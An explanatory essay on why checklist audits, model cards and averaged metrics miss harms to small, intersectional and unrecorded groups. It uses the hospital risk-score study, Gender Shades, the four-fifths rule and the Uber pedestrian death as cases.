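# How checklist-based AI audits and model cards miss harms to small groups and unusual cases

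## What audits, checklists and model cards are meant to do

An algorithmic audit examines an AI system, or how an organisation built and used it, against stated criteria. The practice spread during the 2010s, as researchers and users found that commercial systems for detecting faces, scoring criminal defendants and moderating comments made systematic errors about particular groups. Standard documents came into use alongside audits. The best known is the model card, a short summary of a trained model's intended use, test results, limitations and risks. Organisations that build or use AI are now asked, and in some places legally required, to produce such material.

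A checklist audit assesses a system against a list of steps, documents or statistics that was fixed before the auditors looked at the system. An organisation that has carried out all the required steps has achieved procedural compliance, but this alone does not establish how the system affects people.

Completing an audit or checklist presumably provides some evidence about whether a system is harmful. A team that has tested its model separately on women and men is more likely to know about a gap between them than a team that hasn't. But concluding that a system does no serious harm because the team took every step assumes that the steps would have revealed any such harm. That assumption is least plausible for groups with few people in the data.

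### Three kinds of edge-case harm

Edge-case harm is harm to people in small groups or unusual situations. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) gives an everyday example, in which an imagined company wants its photo booths to take the picture whenever software detects a smile.

The booth may not work for a small group. Raji and colleagues mention people with autism, whose expressions can differ from the ones the software learned to recognise, so the camera may never take their picture.

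The software may fail an intersectional group, meaning people who share two or more characteristics. It could have decent results for men and for older people, and still keep photographing older men who aren't smiling.

The system may also fail someone in a rare situation, such as a person whose mouth is half numb after a visit to the dentist. Testers would not think to list people in that situation as a group, so the test results will have no row for them, however finely the developer breaks the results down.

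The same three patterns do little harm when they spoil a photograph, but they can cause people to lose their income when the software screens job applicants or benefit claims.

### Datasheets, FactSheets and model cards

The main documents all date from 2018. The datasheet is named after the sheet that comes with every electronic component and lists its operating characteristics and test results. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar document for every machine learning dataset, with questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Under composition, the creators state whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, such as age or gender groups, and how large each one is.

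Gebru and colleagues revised the datasheet questions for about a year, partly with product teams at two large US technology companies. They found that teams were likely to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were grouped in a separate section, so they moved each question to the stage of work where it applied. They also reworded questions to discourage yes/no answers. They did not intend the questions as a checklist, or a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains. They also did not think a datasheet could always reveal bias, because finding bias often requires demographic labels, which a dataset's creators may not have, sometimes for good privacy reasons.

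*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), from IBM Research, builds on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a supplier's written assurance that a product meets a standard. Such declarations are often voluntary, and the supplier runs the tests. A FactSheet covers a whole AI service, because a service may chain several models together, and components that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination. Arnold and colleagues wanted suppliers to report each performance measure separately for the categories that matter to customers, such as age groups, regions or genders. They were wary of letting suppliers choose the measures, since a supplier may pick conditions that make the product look good. They expected that the highest-stakes services might eventually need outside certification, as children's toys already do in the United States.

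The model card came a few months after the datasheet. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model be accompanied by a record of one or two pages with nine sections.

| Section | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training methods, licence, contact address |
| Intended use | Main uses and users; uses that are out of scope |
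| Factors | Groups of people, instruments (such as cameras) and environments (such as lighting) that may change performance; which of these the developer tested |
| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds, estimates of uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing |
| Training data | The same where possible; otherwise at least the distribution over groups |
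| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor singly, and for factors in combination |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks to life or health, possible harms and who would suffer them, mitigations |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the test data, further tests, advice on use |

The seventh section is central to the proposal. In it, Mitchell and colleagues called for disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting test results separately for each group instead of as one overall figure. They wanted this for intersections of groups too, and cited a legal case as their reason. Emma DeGraffenreid took part in a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of refusing to hire Black women. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired many women, as secretaries, and many Black people, for factory work.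 But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men.

The model card was meant from the start to expose uneven performance, and in the original paper it did. One of the paper's two sample cards describes a smile detector much like the one in the photo booth, tested on a public collection of celebrity photographs. The share of "smiling" verdicts that were wrong was much higher among older men than in other groups. Men as a whole were more affected by the opposite error, missed smiles. A developer who saw only the figures for men might have tried to fix the missed smiles and never noticed the false ones.

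The other sample card covers a classifier for toxic comments. Its first version did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already discovered. A later version performed much more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues thought that a routine card might let developers catch such faults earlier, which seems reasonable provided that developers fill in the breakdowns.

The template deliberately allows for gaps in evaluation. Developers list the relevant factors and the factors they evaluated, then explain any differences. For the smile detector, the relevant factors included race and skin type, but the evaluation covered only gender and age because the photographs had no other demographic labels. Every section of the card was filled in, even though nobody had measured how the model performs on darker skin. This gap is disclosed in the card, but someone who checks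 only that the card exists will miss it.

Mitchell and colleagues, who introduced model cards, wrote that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended using them alongside outside audits, adversarial testing and better channels for user feedback.

### Fairness checklists

Many AI ethics checklists appeared in the same years, mostly to turn published principles into something engineers could act on. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, found that most existing checklists consisted of yes/no questions, which made difficult decisions look like simple compliance. Few had been designed with input from the people who would have to use them.

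After several airline crashes in the 1980s, researchers studied how pilots used their checklists. They found that crews skipped or bundled items that seemed to duplicate other checks. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own routines.

Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, through interviews and then workshops in which participants marked up each item. The checklist covers six stages of a system's life: envision, define, prototype, build, launch and evolve. Its items are tasks, some of them demanding. At the envision stage, the team considers whether the system should exist at all. At the prototype stage, the team tests the system with a range of users even if it has met every fairness criterion, because there may be harms that the criteria don't cover.

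In the preamble to *AI Fairness Checklist*, Madaio tells teams that completing the items "will not guarantee fairness". He also warns that considering each group separately may obscure harms to people who belong to several. The list is meant to start conversations that would not otherwise happen, and teams have to adapt it to their own product. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of adapting such resources, since one written for every use can be too general for any particular one.

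### The internal audit and its five stages

In 2020, Raji and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on model cards, combined these pieces into a full audit procedure for a company to run on its own products before launch. Each of its five stages produces documents.

In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the system is for and what principles the company has committed to. They write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment. Next, in the mapping stage, they interview the engineers and managers, and produce a map of the people involved and a report on this fieldwork. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a technique from safety engineering in which a team lists foreseeable failures and ranks them. In the worked example, the auditors notice at this stage the people whom the photo booth would shut out.

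In the third stage, artifact collection, the auditors gather the datasheets and model cards and use a design checklist to confirm that the product team has produced every document it should have. In the testing stage, they try to make the system fail with inputs chosen for that purpose, including some that combine characteristics such as race and gender. They record the results and chart each risk by likelihood and severity. In the final stage, reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles, agree with the engineers on a plan to reduce the risks, and compile a design history file and a summary report.

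The procedure can end in a decision not to launch. For the photo booth, Raji and colleagues suggested retraining on more varied faces and leaving the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on. Their other hypothetical client wanted software to screen reports of child abuse, where a missed case may lead to a child's death and a false alarm may break up a family. They thought that company might stall or cancel the project.

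Raji and colleagues describe the checklist in this scheme as a "procedural evaluation of the development process", and it comes before the auditors run their own tests. A company that stopped after the third stage would have complete documentation but no independent finding about how the system affects people. Even after all five stages, a company must still decide how close the error rates of different groups need to be, because the framework sets no threshold.

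### Auditing a procedure and auditing an outcome

People use the word "audit" in different senses, which causes some of the confusion about what audits establish. An engineering standard quoted by Raji and colleagues defines an audit as an independent evaluation of whether software products and processes conform to regulations, plans and procedures. An auditor can meet that definition just by comparing records with requirements. Researchers who study discrimination often mean a test of how a system treats people. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) cites a definition on which an audit "involves the collection and analysis of outcomes" from an algorithm, which requires the auditor to run the system or observe it running.

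Bandy reviewed 62 published audits of systems in public use and excluded five studies of how a system was designed and built because they did not substantially test the algorithm. By that standard, examining procedure alone is not an audit. Outcome audits also have gaps. Of the 62 studies, 21 dealt mainly with discrimination, but Bandy singled out discrimination against intersectional groups as needing more attention.

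Raji and colleagues support fixed audit procedures with evidence from tax audits. Surveys in several countries suggest that companies are more willing to respect an auditor's findings, and to pay, when the auditor follows an established and vetted method. If the auditor makes up the criteria along the way, companies may dispute them. This is a good reason to accept what an auditor finds, but a much weaker reason to be reassured when an auditor using the same method finds nothing, since the method may never have led anyone to look in the right place.

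Who does the auditing also matters. Internal auditors work for the organisation they audit, so they can see training data and intermediate versions of a model, and they can step in before launch. But they share their employer's interests, and Raji and colleagues warned that audits could become "acts of reputation management". Critics who call auditing a ritual have taken this worry much further. External auditors are freer to report what they find, but often they can only send inputs to a finished system and record the outputs, and by then the system may already have harmed people. Either kind of auditor can examine procedure or outcomes, so calling a report "independent" does not show which was examined.

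### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A checklist can include a statistic about outcomes as well as steps and documents. In hiring, the best-known one is the impact ratio, which comes from US employment law. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that a tool or a manager advances. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40, and the women's impact ratio is

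0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The tool in the example passes because its ratio is exactly 0.8. If it had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78.

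One applicant makes the difference, which is a reason to treat the number as a rule of thumb. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, federal agencies will "generally" regard a lower ratio as evidence. Arnold and colleagues likewise noted that no threshold of this kind applies to AI services regardless of context. The rule's future is uncertain. The Code's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) were still in force in June 2026. But Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, a description that fits these.

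Unlike a completed form, the impact ratio measures something that happens to people. But someone has to decide which groups to compute it for, and the rule refers to "any race, sex, or ethnic group". An employer that behaved as DeGraffenreid said General Motors did could show ratios above 0.8 for women and for Black applicants, while the ratio for Black women would be zero and might never be calculated.

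## Harms that the audit never asks about

Several decisions set an audit's scope before testing starts: which groups to compare, what counts as part of the system, whether to accept its objective as given, and which situations to try. People usually test the product they are responsible for, with the data they have, against the purpose the client named. But each of these choices excludes some harms, and a more careful test within the same scope won't find them.

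### Where the system ends

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, draws attention to the harm a navigation app can do to people who may never open it. Its route recommendations can speed up traffic across a city while depriving local shops of customers by steering passers-by away. An auditor would naturally check how well the app serves different drivers, but even a detailed breakdown of results by user group will leave out the shopkeepers, because they aren't users.

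A boundary can also be too tight around one step of a longer process. Employers may use software at several stages of hiring, and Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*, argue that developers will not make hiring fair by looking only at the metrics of each tool. Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose an employer uses three screening tools in sequence, and each advances women at 0.9 times the rate of men. Every tool passes the four-fifths rule. The impact ratio for the whole process is

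0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

which fails it. Three vendors could each publish a truthful, passing audit, and nobody would have audited the hiring.

### The objective: health costs and health needs

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to pick the patients likely to benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

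The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. They also knew the software's inputs and the quantity its developer had trained it to predict, which outside auditors rarely learn. The software gave each patient a risk score and automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

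The developer had left race out of the inputs. The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost over the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care over that year cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for white patients. Their diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia were also more severe. Yet Black patients generated about $1,801 less in costs a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poverty, lack of transport, distrust and discrimination can all keep sick people from getting care, which lowers their costs. So a model that predicts costs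 accurately will underrate the needs of people who get less care.

Obermeyer and colleagues put this in terms of calibration. A score *R* is calibrated across white patients (*W*) and Black patients (*B*) for some outcome *Y* if

E[*Y* | *R*, *W*] = E[*Y* | *R*, *B*]

that is, if patients with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. The software roughly met this condition when *Y* was cost, and failed it when *Y* was health. An auditor who accepted the developer's choice of *Y* would have found almost nothing wrong.

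To estimate the damage, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer cut-off. They replaced the healthier white patient just above the line with the sicker Black patient just below it, repeating the swap until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase comes from the swapping exercise, although Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe it as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on other targets, the gains were smaller but still large.

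| What the model predicts | Black patients in the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits, hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three targets are defensible and perform similarly overall, but the racial make-up of the selected group differs almost twofold between them.

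The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The problem was fairly easy to repair once somebody had looked at the objective. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

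### Which questions would have caught it

This software would have passed many standard checklist questions. It didn't use race, it predicted costs as accurately for Black patients as for white ones, and doctors reviewed its output. Their review made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had drawn at random from patients with similar scores, a gap that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

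Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those the software automatically identified, so their selection rate was about 1.6 times the white rate. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have calculated an impact ratio of about 0.63 for white patients and might have wrongly concluded that the software disadvantaged them. The software selected Black patients more often because they were sicker, but it still selected too few of them.

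*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, which uses this case as an example, includes the directly relevant question of whether the target is a good stand-in for what the system is supposed to serve. But a developer could have answered yes in good faith. Sicker patients do cost more on average, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, it judged them by how well they predicted costs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that under a conventional test of validity, cost would have counted as a valid measure and the model would have passed.

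Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to name every proxy and explain why it represents the underlying goal. They think this would have made it impossible to treat the gap between cost and need as a minor modelling choice. That seems optimistic, since the industry had an explanation ready. The question probably works only if auditors have to answer it with evidence, by comparing the best available measure of the real goal between groups with the same score. This doesn't have to take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method that can pick the least biased of three candidate targets using data from 1,024 patients, but someone must first propose more than one target.

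The same problem occurs outside medicine. Obermeyer and colleagues note that policing software predicts recorded crime, which depends partly on whom the police watch, and that hiring software predicts past hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings.

### A fair way to do something terrible

An objective can be wrong even when no proxy distorts it. Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) argue this through satire in *A Mulching Proposal*. They pose as researchers advising a company that turns elderly people into food. Its software searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, uses photographs to find those who look over 60, and sends drones to collect them. The researchers audit the software for fairness, accountability and transparency, principles found in many proposals for ethical algorithms.

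The fairness check compares how often the software selects people to be killed across 30 subgroups, defined by race and gender identity. It selects 44.6% of white cisgender (non-transgender) men and smaller shares of every other subgroup, down to 0.7% in one. After the company collects data on 3,000 more people, the rates all lie between 41.2% and 55.8%. The rate for white cisgender men is still 44.6%, so the gap narrows only because the software selects more people from the other subgroups.

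For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object and passes those who do to a human operator, who can reverse the decision. Relatives have 30 days to appeal, and if they win, the company supplies another elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind the decision and the person's scores, and the public can try the model on a website.

A single counterexample is enough to show that a set of criteria is not sufficient, and the system in the satire has similar rates across groups, a right of appeal and full disclosure, yet it is used for mass murder. Parity requires only that rates be similar across groups, however high they are. The mock auditors also break their results down by race and gender but never by age or social isolation, although the victims are the old and the lonely. An auditor who accepts the system's objective will tend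 to overlook the group it targets, because a high rate in that group looks like a sign that the system is working.

Although the audit could be called a caricature, a company with a ten-second appeal can truthfully tick a box marked "people can contest decisions". Few advocates of accountability would accept so short an appeal. The repaired system still fails a strict test because 44.2% of Asian-American trans men escape selection, compared with 58.8% of white non-binary people, a ratio of 0.75. Another round of data collection might close that gap.

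A better objection is that many procedures do examine a system's purpose. Madaio and colleagues' checklist has teams consider whether the system should exist, and Raji and colleagues' audit can end with a cancelled launch. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, includes a decision on whether to go ahead, and that UNESCO's ethical impact assessment covers whether adopting AI is justified. So the satire counts against audits confined to its three principles, but much less against auditing in general. It also gives no evidence of how often real auditors approve bad purposes. Killing pensioners is obviously wrong without an audit, but the hard cases are those where people disagree about the purpose, and an auditor has no obvious authority to settle them.

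A sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), updates the satire for large language models. The new system adapts to the values of different societies, some of which might prefer to mulch women or immigrants. It accommodates every view about whom to select, but nobody raises the possibility of selecting no one.

### Groups that nobody records

Even if the boundary and the objective are sound, an auditor can compare only the groups that appear in the data. Datasets tend to cover what governments record, such as legal gender. Legal requirements can narrow the list further. New York City's law on hiring tools, for example, requires figures for sex, race and ethnicity but not for disability. Tomasev and colleagues call sexual orientation and gender identity "unobserved characteristics". Sometimes the people who designed the data collection never thought to include them. In other cases no fixed label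 would be right, because people's understanding of their gender or sexuality can change over time and between social settings.

Audits often lack data on sexual orientation because collecting it would be dangerous. People whose orientation is exposed can lose their jobs, and in countries that criminalise homosexuality they can be imprisoned or killed. Governments therefore restrict the collection of such data. This protects applicants from employers who would deliberately discriminate, but if an employer has no record of its applicants' orientation, an auditor can't calculate an impact ratio for it, and unintended discrimination by hiring software goes undetected. Tomasev and colleagues cite research in which people scored résumés lower if the résumés contained items associated with queerness, and software trained on past decisions could easily learn the same bias.

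To protect patients' identities, medical researchers routinely strip HIV status and substance use from the data they publish. A model built without those variables may make worse predictions for the patients this is meant to protect, and nobody can measure how much worse. In validation, one model for predicting who would contract HIV caught 46.4% of future cases among men and none among women. Its developers could see this failure because their data recorded sex, but an equally complete failure among transgender patients might have gone unnoticed.

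Auditors could infer the missing characteristic from other data, but software that infers sexual orientation for an audit can expose people just as effectively as software built to persecute them. Researchers have trained models to infer orientation or gender identity from clinical notes so that they can check the quality of care. These models may well identify patients who never told their doctors.

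Asking for volunteers is safer, but only some people will come forward, and they may not be typical. Some training methods aim to limit the worst error for any group that a computer could pick out, with or without a label. Tomasev and colleagues consider these methods promising but want more research. An auditor would still struggle to confirm that such a method had worked for a particular unlabelled group.

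Being in the data isn't always in people's interest. In *A Mulching Proposal*, a satirical paper about an algorithm that selects elderly people to be turned into slurry, no subgroup of transgender or non-binary people had a selection rate above 3.4% until the auditors noticed them. Leaving a group out of a results table may therefore be the right choice, but an auditor can't treat the missing row as a finding of no harm.

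### People who fit no group

For disabled people, better records would only partly help. Treviranus (2017), in *Start Your Machine Learning Engines and Race to the Edge!*, describes a friend, Adam, who has cerebral palsy and gets around the city by pushing his wheelchair backwards with his feet. He looks over his shoulder, goes faster than most pedestrians and doesn't travel in a straight line. At intersections, a well-meaning stranger may grab the chair and push him back onto the pavement. Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, expected automated vehicles to interpret his behaviour no better than strangers do.

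DREDF, a US disability rights organisation, reports such a test. A researcher showed a vehicle model images of a friend who propels herself backwards in a wheelchair. The model did not recognise her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should proceed through the intersection, where it would have hit her. The researcher is probably Treviranus, since the details closely match Adam's apart from the pronoun. DREDF calls the evidence anecdotal, and one model's response is little evidence of how often deployed vehicles make such mistakes. But it does show that a system can completely fail someone because they move in an unexpected way.

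Adding more disabled people to the training data may not be enough. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 people includes 20,000 disabled people, in proportion to the population, split evenly among 2,000 different ways of moving. Each pattern then has ten examples, or 0.01% of the data. A model can fail on any one of these patterns with almost no loss of overall accuracy. Adam would still be an outlier, even though disabled people as a category would be fully represented.

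Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), also known as CAN-ASC-6.2, treats this as a distinct kind of harm. The standard, which came out in December 2025, is voluntary. As OCAD University reports, Treviranus chaired the committee that wrote it. It defines "statistical discrimination" as the negative impact of statistical reasoning on people far from the average in the data, and distinguishes this from biased data because proportional representation cannot cure it. (Economists use the same phrase for something else, the practice of judging individuals by the average of their group.)

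The standard requires organisations to report performance separately for people with disabilities and to reassess whether a dataset is suitable each time they use it for a new task. Before subjecting people with disabilities to AI-assisted decisions, organisations must get their informed consent and offer an equivalent alternative. For example, a blind student facing exam software that monitors eye movements must be able to choose a human supervisor without penalty. Organisations must also keep a public registry of harms, barriers and contested decisions. The registry covers low-impact decisions too, because small harms can add up.

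The requirement for separate results is hard to reconcile with the standard's own reasoning. A single figure for "people with disabilities" averages over people who may have little in common, so good results for most wheelchair users could hide a complete failure for Adam. A finer breakdown would help, but according to the standard, disability data is so distinctive that it easily identifies people.

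Alternatives and registries seem more promising, because they don't require anyone to have foreseen the person concerned. Adam does not need to belong to a category to ask for a human decision or report a harm. However, these measures cost money, and an organisation could provide them in name only. They are also better suited to decisions that people apply for or at least know about. Someone crossing the road, for example, has no chance to refuse the software in an oncoming car.

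### A pedestrian outside the crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

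Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to investigators quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. Smart Cities Dive reports that Uber had not programmed the system to react to jaywalkers, and that the system's label for her kept changing. *Blind Spot*, another account of the crash, adds that the software restarted its tracking with each new label, so it did not register that she was moving into the car's path. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car, travelling at 40 miles per hour, was about 20 metres away. Uber's developers had switched off emergency braking and steering because these behaved erratically.

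The design did not cover Herzberg's situation, although it wasn't rare on that street and she did not belong to a small group in any relevant sense. Streetsblog USA reports that pedestrians had crossed there before and that the nearest crosswalk was 360 feet away. Testing the situations listed in the design would not have revealed the fault, but a tester who spent a few evenings beside the road might have found it.

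Scope does not explain everything. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video and that, less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. As with the hospital doctors, the human check made up for little of what the software missed.

Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan and no separate safety division, so this was not a failure of a thorough procedure. The case supports the narrower conclusion that a system can detect someone in time and still hit them because its designers did not provide for what the person was doing. The omission was avoidable, since Uber told the investigators that its later software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

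The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, responded to an NTSB recommendation that it require safety self-assessments from companies testing automated vehicles (NHTSA, 2020). Such an assessment would help only if it covered what the vehicle does in situations the company did not design for.

### What a defensible scope statement contains

A developer could fairly reply that every finite test needs a scope, and that critics can always name something outside it. Ten yes-or-no personal characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and checking each in twenty situations would mean 20,480 cases to test. A fixed scope also lets outsiders compare systems and stops auditors from adjusting the criteria after seeing the results.

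The reply justifies limiting an audit's scope, but it doesn't justify the usual reading of a pass. A pass means only that the audit found no disparity between the groups it compared, on the target it used, in the situations it covered. Concluding from this that the system is fair assumes that nothing important lay outside the scope. A scope statement is defensible if a reader can use it to judge that assumption. The table shows what such a statement might contain, using Obermeyer and colleagues' hospital as the example.

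| Choice | What the organisation states | Example: selecting patients for extra care |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Which software, human decisions and affected outsiders the audit includes | The score, the cut-offs, the doctors' decisions, and patients who miss out on a place |
| Objective | The real goal, the proxy for it, and evidence that the proxy works for each group | Goal: meet health needs. Proxy: next year's costs. Evidence: chronic conditions at equal scores, by race |
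| Groups | Those tested, those relevant but untested, and the reason | Tested: Black and white patients. Untested: people with more than one racial or ethnic identity, because of how the researchers sorted the records |
| Situations | Those tested, those foreseen but excluded, and what the system does in them | Tested: insured primary care patients. Excluded: people without insurance |
| Authority | Who made these choices, whom they consulted, and which alternatives they rejected | Who chose cost over a measure of illness, and whether patients had a say |
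| Use | Conclusions and uses that the results do not support | Equal scores do not mean equal health |
| Revision | Events that reopen the scope | Complaints, successful appeals, or a gap in later health outcomes |

Privacy matters most in the row on groups. An organisation can state that it did not test for sexual orientation, and explain why, without collecting any personal data. The row on authority is based on Ragnedda and Ruiu's demand that audits identify who defined the problem and that affected communities be able to influence a system's objectives before deployment.

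An annex to the Canadian standard contains a good model for the row on use. It considers three uses of one imagined facial recognition dataset, each with different consequences for people the data doesn't represent. The data comes from 100,000 people, over 90% of them without disabilities, and was collected in controlled laboratory settings. It would be appropriate for software that helps flight attendants check passport photographs, if a person can make the identification immediately and disabled travellers face no delay. For a busy station, it would be acceptable only after validation under varied lighting and camera angles and with facial differences, and only if travellers who opt out or aren't recognised have another way through. It would be inappropriate for a door that can't be opened any other way.

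A list of untested groups and situations cannot include those that nobody has thought of. People outside the development team, including participants in community-led testing, will think of more, and a registry of complaints will eventually reveal others. Developers also have an incentive to leave groups off the list, because a developer who names twenty untested groups looks worse than a competitor who names none, even if the competitor tested fewer groups. Candid lists are therefore unlikely to become common unless regulators or customers require them from every developer.

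## How a passing average hides failures

An audit can compare the right groups on the right target and still miss a serious failure if it averages the results into a single figure. Everyone else's successes can dilute a small group's errors, and a surplus in one place can cancel out a shortfall in another.

Suppose a system makes errors for 40% of the people in a group that accounts for 1% of its users, and for 2% of everyone else. The overall error rate is

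0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0238

so the developer can truthfully report an accuracy of 97.6%. Repairing the fault completely, so that the small group also had a 2% error rate, would raise accuracy only to 98.0%. If the system failed every single member of the group, accuracy would still be 97.0%. A developer whose goal is overall accuracy has little reason to look for the problem. Cutting everyone else's error rate from 2% to 1.6% would improve the headline figure slightly more than ending the small group's twentyfold disadvantage.

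An average can also hide failures for large groups when those failures cancel out. Suppose groups A and B each have 500 applicants for a warehouse job and 500 for a finance job, and one tool screens for both jobs.

| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 250 of 500 (50%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 1.20 |
| Finance | 250 of 500 (50%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.60 |
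| Both together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 0.90 |

Group B's pooled impact ratio of 0.90 passes the four-fifths rule, but its ratio in finance is only 0.60, below the rule's 0.80 threshold. Applicants rejected in finance don't benefit when other people are hired at the warehouse.

Pooling can also raise a false alarm. Suppose the tool selects 60% of warehouse applicants and 20% of finance applicants, whichever group they belong to. If 800 of A's 1,000 applicants choose the warehouse and 800 of B's 1,000 choose finance, the pooled rates are 52% and 28%, an impact ratio of 0.54, even though the tool selects both groups at the same rate within each job. So an auditor can't treat the pooled ratio as a cautious first check that will at least catch the worst cases.

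### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known demonstration of dilution, tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Most people in two existing collections of test photographs had lighter skin (79.6% and 86.2%), so the researchers gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, countries whose parliaments include many women. A dermatologist assigned each person to one of six skin types, which the researchers divided into three lighter and three darker types.

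| Error rate for | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| All women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| All darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The programs misclassified the gender of between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women, even though their overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that a company might use such an overall figure to argue that its product was ready for sale.

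Breaking the results down by one characteristic at a time reveals a gap but understates it. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% for darker-skinned people, but the rate was 34.5% for darker-skinned women and 0.7% for darker-skinned men. A developer who saw only the 16.5% might have looked for a general problem with dark skin, even though darker-skinned men had the lowest error rate of any group.

The overall figure also rises when the test set includes fewer of the people the software fails. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the parliamentarians but 4.4% of the people in an older US government benchmark. If each group's error rate stayed the same, Microsoft's program would have scored about 97.8% on the older benchmark's mix of faces instead of 93.7%, and IBM's about 94.9% instead of 87.9%.

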